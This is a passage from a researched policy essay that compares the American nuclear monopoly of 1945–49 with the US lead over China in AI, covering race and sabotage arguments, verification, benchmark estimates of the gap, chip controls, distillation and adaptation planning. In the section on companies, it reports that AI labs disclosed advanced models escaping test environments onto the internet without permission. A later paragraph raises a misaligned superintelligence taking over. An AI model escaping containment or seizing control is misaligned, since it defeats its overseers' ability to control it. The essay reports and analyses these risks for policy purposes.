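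His main argument is about safety. A leader may need to stop for six months, at the moment of fastest progress, to make sure that it can control its own systems. It could do so with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would probably keep racing. He considers a treaty fanciful while the race is close, since either side could win a decisive advantage by breaking out of it. He thinks the United States should instead use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. He says the United States did this with nuclear weapons, by offering help with peaceful uses in return for non-proliferation, and that no other path has worked.

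The dates do not support this reading very well. President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, four years after Joe-1, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, two specialists in nuclear policy, review the record in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval retells in Russian. Washington and Moscow both backed the inspections. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway. The precedent is of two rivals with large arsenals restraining weaker countries, some of them allies, whereas Aschenbrenner needs a case of a leader imposing terms on its main competitor. The United States attempted that with the Baruch Plan.

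Expecting a long lead can also make a leader less interested in bargaining, as it did with Baruch's team. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives the leader time for caution is stronger, but the leader has to know roughly how much time it has, and American estimates of the lead in 1945 ranged from three to twenty years.

### Sabotage

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued instead that a country bidding for an AI monopoly would provoke its rivals into sabotage. The rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on model training, and could go on to attack power plants and data centres. If every government knows this, none should risk the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in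 which each side held back because the other could still retaliate after being hit.

How much a rival should fear another country's lead in AI depends on whether AI could defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls this "a high bar" but lists weapons that might clear it. In earlier decades, technology generally moved slowly enough for each side to protect its forces in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that AI could end that, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises the same worry.

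In a podcast conversation written up by Rodriguez, two guests argue that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the actual target, so a leader could hardly ever be confident enough to launch one. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a hypothetical arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30. Truman did not risk nuclear retaliation, since the Soviet Union had no bombs, and he still lacked a decisive advantage. A country that leads in AI but faces a nuclear-armed rival starts from a worse position than Truman did.

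The monopoly years offer little direct support for the prediction of sabotage. Stalin did not attack Hanford or Oak Ridge. He had no good means of doing so, and his agents inside the American project were more useful copying plans than wrecking equipment. A rival with good access to an AI company would face the same choice between copying and sabotage. The United States, as the leader, did try to obstruct its rival. It bombed a German uranium plant and made a plan, later abandoned, to contaminate the Bitterfeld calcium. Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly answer that they are describing what happens before a monopoly exists, and that by August 1945 it was too late for Stalin to prevent one.

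### The trap in racing

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. A government races because it believes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both beliefs are true, a rival that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman also warn that haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of the AI, and that the power superintelligence confers could undermine democracy in the winning country.

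The argument depends on how governments value winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two governments rates mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between them at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half, so the problem is trust, and inspection can help. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always more than 4*p*, so no amount of trust will help. Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that a clear-sighted government would rate racing alone at 3, whereas Baruch's team would have rated it at 5.

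AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that advocates of a race misjudge what winning would bring, and cites what followed the nuclear monopoly. The bomb brought the United States great influence, then an arms race that led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has imagined a lead in AI producing an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of American dominance after the Soviet collapse. AI Frontiers calls this a mirage. The crisis is good evidence that getting the bomb first did not bring lasting safety. It is weaker evidence that a bid for monopoly provokes war, because it came thirteen years after the monopoly ended, and the monopoly itself provoked no Soviet attack. The American bomb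 did prompt Stalin to order a crash programme in August 1945 to build a Soviet one.

The wartime race with Germany suits the argument better. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that no other country had a serious bomb programme during the war. Germany had decided not to pursue a bomb, and the American effort to beat it brought nuclear weapons into existence sooner. The article's author still thinks the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany.

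### A Baruch Plan for AI

Some writers want to revive the 1946 idea of giving one international body a monopoly, this time on the most advanced AI. They think this would make cheating easier to spot, the same advantage that Oppenheimer's group saw in international ownership.

Others borrow from the later nuclear order. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have suggested regulators modelled on nuclear ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed that only countries with adequate domestic rules should be allowed powerful AI chips. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon complain that AI writers tend to confuse two kinds of inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control inspectors check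 whether rival states are keeping an agreement with each other. There is no general template for the second kind.

Rivals can fail to agree on inspection even when their positions are close. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a warning for AI from the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, when the two sides differed only on the number of inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept two or three. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

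Stalin's objection that inspectors would reveal the location of sites to enemy bombers would be weaker for AI, because satellites can already see large data centres. But inspectors would have to check what the computers were doing, and the software on them is what the owner most wants to keep from rivals. The problem of who goes first would also remain, particularly if the leader insisted on inspecting everyone else before giving up its own models.

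### Where bombs and AI differ

AI improves by degrees, whereas a bomb either explodes or doesn't. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), thinks this race has no finish line. He compares improvements in the best models to raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers and hardly anybody else. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may not be good enough. A follower can also become dangerous by reaching a certain level of capability, however far ahead the leader is. This weakens any lesson that depends on a single date when the lead ends, and strengthens Gordin's point that predicting when a rival will catch up is meaningless without saying in which capability.

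Detection is harder as well. A nuclear test throws debris into the atmosphere, but a company can train a powerful model and use it privately for months. Some advances are public, though. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that within days of a release by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project on the scale that superintelligence requires. A commenter on a forum summary of *The Manhattan Trap* disagrees, suggesting that a few hundred brilliant people and a few thousand chips might be enough. The commenter may well be underestimating the computing needed, but nobody can be sure.

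American forecasters made their mistake before the Soviet test, when they missed the start of the first Soviet reactor. An AI project may consist entirely of stages that outsiders can miss, with no equivalent of Joe-1 to reveal the mistake. This strengthens the lesson about late forecasts. It also makes deterrence by sabotage less reliable, since a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

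The four years of the nuclear monopoly are no guide to how long a lead in AI would last, because software is much easier to copy than a bomb. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale notes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, while cyberweapons need only a computer. Stalin had the stolen design but still had to build an industry to produce the bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters needs only enough chips to run it. A company can also give its model away, and as Panda and LaRoche observe, nobody released a usable bomb to the public.

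Chips can be counted, though, and Hendrycks and his co-authors treat them much as earlier planners treated fissile material. Groves's attempt to corner uranium probably gained only about a year before new deposits were found. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, so a rival can't discover a new supply of them in the same way. But Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could already make chips good enough to compete, though at a higher cost. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a given model needs.

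### Companies, fear and control

The historian Adam Tooze considers the truly new part of the danger to be that private companies are building AI, whereas governments built the bomb. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI Race Is Not Today's Manhattan Project", 2026), he traces AI to the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising, and argues that invoking Los Alamos gives a cleaned-up picture of it. A company cannot sign a treaty or organise civil defence. Truman had no domestic competitor, but a company that slows down may be overtaken by a rival in the same city.

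That makes the comparison less useful as a model for action but its lesson about delay more pressing. In 1945 the American government already owned every atomic plant in the country, yet it did not put them under a civilian commission until 1 January 1947, when more than a third of the monopoly period had passed. A government that first has to establish its authority over private companies could easily take longer. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue on similar grounds in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks.

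AI has also had no shock comparable to Hiroshima. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Panda and LaRoche mention reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. The reports alarmed Washington, but Panda and LaRoche doubt that they will produce lasting political pressure, since they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused harm on a large scale. This weakens hopes for a treaty, because public fear did much to carry the radical proposals of 1946 as far as they got. It also fits the history of civil defence, on which Congress did not act before the Korean War, even after Hiroshima and Joe-1. The lack of a single shock may help the leader in AI, however. Stalin learned from Hiroshima that the bomb worked and was worth any sacrifice, and a quieter advance might not set off such a determined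 pursuit.

The deepest difference between the atomic bomb and AI is that a bomb has no aims of its own, so the Americans worried about who would have it, not whether it would turn on them. IAPS lists the possibility that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from its makers', might take over, in which case building it first would not help the winner. This possibility weakens every lesson that treats a lead as simply an advantage. It also gives rivals a common interest in careful development that Truman and Stalin lacked, since building the American bomb more carefully would not have made it less threatening to the Soviets. Rivals will act on that interest only if both believe in the danger. Even then, Aschenbrenner expects that governments which take the danger seriously will also see how much power is at stake, and race harder.

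### The critics of September 2026

Panda and LaRoche grant that AI resembles nuclear technology in its power, its mixture of good and bad uses, and its effect on great-power rivalry. But they argue that people who want to copy the nuclear order give it too much credit. Several countries abandoned the bomb because of its cost or a change of government, and luck played a large part in preventing nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American planners did not know how many nuclear weapons were already on the island, and a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

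Gibbons examines command and control in a *War on the Rocks* article from the same month. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and she finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions, but the harm would come later and indirectly, when other people misuse a model that a company has released. She wants the government to have the space and time to deal with threats from advanced AI, a goal that most students of the monopoly would share.

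Defenders of the comparison can reply that much of this criticism concerns the decades after 1949, and that failures such as the Baruch Plan and the civil defence of 1948 can still show which mistakes to avoid. Panda himself finds the nuclear experience useful on verification. He and McKeon write that politics has obstructed verification more than technology has, and they advise preparing the technical work before an agreement looks likely. In 1945, by contrast, Byrnes gave Bush a week's notice.

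Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, offers a simpler defence of the nuclear comparison. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he argues that if the people building AI believe it could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments should not leave it almost unregulated in private hands. His argument depends on the dangers being similar in size, even if chips are not much like uranium. But it doesn't settle what the rules should be, and AI, as a general-purpose technology, has far more legitimate users than plutonium.

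A defender of the analogy can also argue that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI strengthen its warning. If the United States misjudged its rival and mostly failed to prepare when the dangerous material was countable, the test was detectable and the government owned the factories, it should expect to do worse with AI, where it lacks those advantages. This argument is persuasive about forecasting and preparation. It is less persuasive about controlling supply, because a few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, which makes them easier to monitor than anything Groves had to track.

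## 2023 to 2026: estimates of the AI lead

The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, K3 practically equalled Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the cost. But within a week, a British and an American government institute had tested K3's hacking skills and found it well behind the leading American models. Both accounts may be right. ORE's analysts had no Soviet bomb to examine, whereas people who estimate the lead in AI can test the rival's models. Their estimates still differ, mostly because they test different things.

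### From a year ahead to "caught up"

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that unnamed people once assumed the United States led by more than a year. Early evidence supported that assumption. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on the WeirdML benchmark, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, and that the model that matched it, Llama-3-405B, was also American.

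The next interval was much shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, the first highly capable open-weight model of this kind. A forecast based on the GPT-4 interval would have put R1 no earlier than the autumn of 2025, at least eight months after its actual release.

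Opinion then swung too far the other way, much as it had among American analysts after Joe-1. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recalls that everyone suddenly said China had caught up, and that the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. R1 had not fully caught up. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) surely exaggerate when they claim that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1. But they think the best Chinese models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its revenue.

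More cautious statements have held up better. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, wrote in December 2025 that China was behind "but not by years". Every measurement since has been consistent with this, but a gap of a few weeks would have been too. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, which is specific enough to test. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months.

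### Measuring the gap

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a clear definition. Take an open-weight model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. (A closed model is one whose parameters the developer keeps private.) GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on one general index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

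The best closed model at that point scored 60, and nobody yet knew how many months it would take to gain the other nine points. Such measurements all give the time since the leader was where the follower is now, but a planner needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. These two times are equal only if both sides keep improving at a similar pace, so anyone who uses a measured gap as a lead estimate is making a forecast.

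The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, its Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025, Epoch had put the gap at three months, or 7 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap, so the change from three months to four may not mean much.

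CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and fits an ability θ to each model and a difficulty δ to each task. The probability that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task exactly as hard as the model is able. In May 2026 CAISI used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind. On CAISI's published scale, on a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

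DeepSeek's own results had implied a gap of only two months. The two estimates differed largely because of the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92. On a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 60. Developers may train on public problems, deliberately or not, and strong models all score near the top of the easier tests. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek had no reason to do.

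*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. Taking over one network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

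The table includes these figures and some others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability and hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer findings, one from a test of how well models read photographs of half-built furniture. The Decoder reported the figure from Lyptus Research, which compared the length of hacking tasks that models can complete.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
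|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields together | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models, general index | 4 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, another general index | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 |
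| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research | Open and closed models, offensive cyber | 5.7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

All the estimates of the lead fall between three and eight months. That is close agreement by the standards of 1949, and the estimates rest on more independent work than the agencies' unanimous endorsement of ORE's date. But the range is still too wide to show whether a plan that takes six months is possible.

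### One dangerous skill

A general index averages over many skills, so it can hide the size of the gap on the skill that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open-weight model is three months behind on four skills and twelve months behind on hacking. The average gap is just under five months, so defenders who rely on it will think they have less than half the time they do. If the model is instead level on hacking and twelve months behind on the other four skills, the average gap is nearly ten months, even though defenders have no time left.

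Real models also lag by different amounts in different areas. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four on cyber. Kimi K3 seems to have been further behind on cyber than overall. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the best result for an attacker, which is to make the target run any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

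Even within hacking, the size of the lead depends on the task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, its August 2026 model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4 per cent at building attacks that exploit flaws, against 78 per cent for Mythos 5. Depending on which result it cited, a news report could truthfully say that China had caught up or that it was far behind.

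A model can also become dangerous before it catches up. K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder. Epoch later tested GLM-5.3 under more realistic conditions, and reported in October 2026 that it had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Epoch's index still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

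### Chips as the new uranium

ORE's analysts expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviets back, and many people now expect a shortage of advanced chips to hold China back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports a calculation by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones. Past progress suggests that this advantage alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about half that.

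IFP explains the missing months mainly by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, almost exactly what others have measured. The analysts presumably knew the measured gap before they started, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks, and the evidence on distillation is thin. Still, IFP asked why the follower was further along than the bottleneck should have allowed, which ORE did not.

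Chips are more plausibly a bottleneck than uranium was in 1949, when the Soviets already had enough for their first bombs. AI companies need chips to train and run each new model, but they do not need a new giant training run for every dangerous skill. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of general text. The two models came out two months apart. Post-training also uses chips. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an estimate that it took up about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55 per cent by late 2026.

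In late November 2026 there were signs that the shortage was hurting Chinese AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips in other Asian countries, and that Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases as a result. The article suggests that the gap, which Mozilla had put at three to six months in September, could grow to nine months. This forecast depends on continued enforcement and on how well Chinese companies manage with Chinese chips, as DeepSeek was already trying to do.

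### The leader's timetable

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) had used the pace of the American project to predict the pace of the Soviet one. People make a similar forecast when they expect Chinese companies to match current American models in about six months. That average is a sensible first guess, but the lag varies widely from one advance to the next. Chinese companies took more than a year to match GPT-4 and four months to produce a rival to o1-preview.

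Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. How soon open-weight models match them will test whether AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months still holds. AISI based that figure on comparisons with earlier models and warned that it is not a forecast for these two.

By one measure, China took about four months to catch up with Mythos Preview. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent at building attacks, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. But Z.ai tested its own model, and DeepSeek's experience shows that a developer's results can be much more favourable than independent ones. Epoch's finding of a six-to-seven-month gap suggests that GLM-5.3 was at the level leading models had reached in January or February, before the jump that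 came with Mythos Preview. In late November, Tom's Hardware still described Chinese models as falling short on cybersecurity. If none had matched Mythos Preview by then, catching up had already taken more than seven months.

### Copying

Unlike the CIA's analysts, AI forecasters often argue about copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and in September that Alibaba had collected 151 million in a single campaign. Many of the exchanges concerned software engineering, which is also the area where Chinese models come closest to American ones.

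ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind others. Distillation is one form of drafting. A company that trails by a few months can also buy the same training data after the price has fallen, or read about methods that others have already paid to test. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning to defend against distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut what distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round it. Distillers can still get access from resellers who use foreign accounts, and they can still copy the software a model writes, because customers must be able to see it. The Decoder suggests that distillation is one reason K3 did so badly at building attacks. This is plausible,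 because American companies block many such requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. If so, copying narrows the gap in general capabilities more than the gap in dangerous ones.

An average catch-up time is a poor guide to what would happen if someone stole a model's parameters, because theft could reduce that time to days. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a theft from past model releases, just as nobody in 1948 could have estimated Fuchs's contribution to the Soviet bomb project from uranium reserves.

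### Caught up at what?

The claim that Chinese models have "caught up" is as vague as the "five years" that Gordin found in the forecasts of the 1940s. Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The site built by K3, a Chinese model, cost $11.91, and the one built by Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. On this task, Chinese models have caught up, and they are ahead on price.

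Percentage estimates of the AI lead are less useful than estimates in months because they don't show how much time a defender has. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28 per cent, on an index that had recently changed its tests. A percentage gap shrinks when both sides approach full marks on an old test and widens when somebody adds a harder one.

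### What outsiders can and cannot test

AI forecasters have a large advantage over ORE because they can test released models directly. Lowenhaupt had to work from shipping papers and samples of calcium. CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on their own servers, and repeated some of Z.ai's published tests to check their setup. They had a 21-page report three weeks after the release. If someone overstates or understates a released model's abilities, others can show the error within weeks, and forecasters can correct their estimates several times a year.

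Nobody outside a company can do this with a model it has not released. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. It estimates that this hides about two more months of American lead, on top of an average gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models. The correction is a guess, and it could change direction if a Chinese company began holding models back.

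American companies also keep secrets from each other. An Anthropic researcher may know what Anthropic will release next spring but not what unreleased models OpenAI or Moonshot has. Groves was in a somewhat similar position, and insiders may be tempted to repeat his mistake of judging a rival by how hard they found the work themselves. Government testers know more if every American company shows them its unreleased models, but they have no such arrangement with companies in Beijing.

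### The exaggerated rival

A government that overestimates its lead will prepare too late, as Truman's did, but underestimating a lead can also cause serious mistakes. Minval, summarising an article in *Foreign Policy*, compares the present race with the missile gap. Fear of that gap hurried Washington into building more missiles.

Qian describes a habit of answering any proposal to regulate American AI with "but China". People justify this answer by citing whatever China has a lot of, whether or not it produces better models. Some cite electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use to an AI company without chips. Others point to Chinese researchers going home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian thinks people keep making such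 claims because they confuse Chinese ambitions with achievements and are still reacting to the shock of January 2025.

When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Better measurement will do little to resolve the question until someone does, because any gap can seem too small. Sacks concluded from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts", but someone else could conclude from the same figure that there was time for a careful test.

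The Cipher Brief puts the American lead at two to three months, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about nine once unreleased models are included. A government that believed the lower figure would refuse a six-month pause for safety work because it would be certain to lose its lead. If the higher figure is right, that government would have given up the safety work for fear of a rival that was further behind than it thought. American companies also have an interest in the lower figure, since they have used competition with China to justify their speed.

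## 2024 to 2026: planning to use a short AI lead

The American lead in AI, whether three months or nine, is too short for most of the preparations that officials considered in the 1940s. In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed planning around the *adaptation buffer*, the time from when people foresee a dangerous AI capability to when it becomes widely available. The buffer can begin before anybody has built the capability, so it can give planners more time than the lead does.

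### Why the buffer opens and closes

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the observation that training the world's best model costs more each year, but once one company has reached a given level of ability, matching it gets cheaper for others because engineers keep improving chips and training methods. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

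At that rate the cost halves about every seven months. If a dangerous skill first took a $100 million training run, someone with $1 million could reproduce it four years later. Mosaic was describing its own product, and other skills may get cheaper more slowly. But most attackers will not need to wait that long, because they can download a capable open-weight model as soon as somebody publishes one.

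The falling cost makes permanent restriction very hard. A government can track who might build the most advanced AI by watching a few giant computing centres, but to track who might build AI with a fixed skill, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. Inspectors would begin with the enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

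The buffer opens when people can clearly foresee the capability and closes when bad actors can easily get it. Its length is

B = w + c

where w is the warning time before a leading company has the capability and c is the catch-up time until it is widely available. With an invented warning of five months and a catch-up time of six, defenders have eleven months. If nobody sees the capability coming, and people take two months to notice that a model has it, then w is minus two and defenders have only four.

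By this definition, the American buffer before the Soviet bomb began in September 1944, when Bush and Conant warned Stimson that the lead would be short. It lasted almost five years, ten months longer than the monopoly, though the government could hardly have spared anyone from the war to use those extra months.

Toner supports lengthening the buffer at both ends. Better forecasting can start it sooner, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that skill had already started. Modest restrictions can delay its end, as when companies keep their newest models private for some months. Forecasts don't limit anyone's access to models, but unlike restrictions, they gain time only if officials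 believe them.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Toner suggests uses for the time, such as teaching utilities about AI-driven attacks and stockpiling protective equipment, but warns that she is not an expert in either field. Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find such measures. They divide the path from an AI system to damage into five steps: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Much of the effort on advanced AI is aimed at the first two steps. Adaptation means assuming the capability will spread and working on the other three.

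Their example of an attack on a power grid shows the difference. A government can help people *avoid* the attack by making it harder or riskier to attempt, such as by detecting intruders better and making agreements to prosecute them abroad. It can *defend* the grid, so that an attempted attack fails, by using AI to find and patch flaws and by sharing information about new methods. It can *remedy* the damage with backup power for hospitals, compensation, and rehearsals for restarting the grid.

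The remedies depend least on a good forecast. A patch protects against one flaw, while a hospital's backup generator works whichever flaw the attacker used and whenever the attack comes. The generator is also useful when a storm cuts the power. Medical stores and rescue teams outside the cities had the same advantage in 1948.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, and measures the result before starting again. They call the capacity to keep doing this *resilience*. Speed matters because a government that takes two years to complete each cycle will be preparing for models that attackers no longer use. The precedents are discouraging, since governments took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its harms.

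### If the time is too short

Toner concedes that the buffer may not be long enough. Several threats could arrive together, or the necessary changes could prove too hard. Somebody could also find a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In that case there would be no buffer, and defenders would have to rely on what they had already prepared.

Toner replies that using the buffer well is still more likely to work than restricting access. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, agree. They think restrictions can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely, and that governments should therefore invest urgently in resilience. These arguments suggest that adaptation may be the better of the two strategies, but not that it will be enough, and Toner does not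 claim that it will. She also limits her argument to misuse, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

A more hopeful reply is that defenders will have better AI than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match by feeding the software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anyone could download fuzzers, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But unlike fuzzers, newer AI models also write the attack. The defender also has to write a repair, test it and get people to install it, while the attacker needs only one system that nobody has updated.

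### Mythos Preview and the repair queue

Anthropic tested this reply in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the programme, which then had about 50 organisations, added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care.

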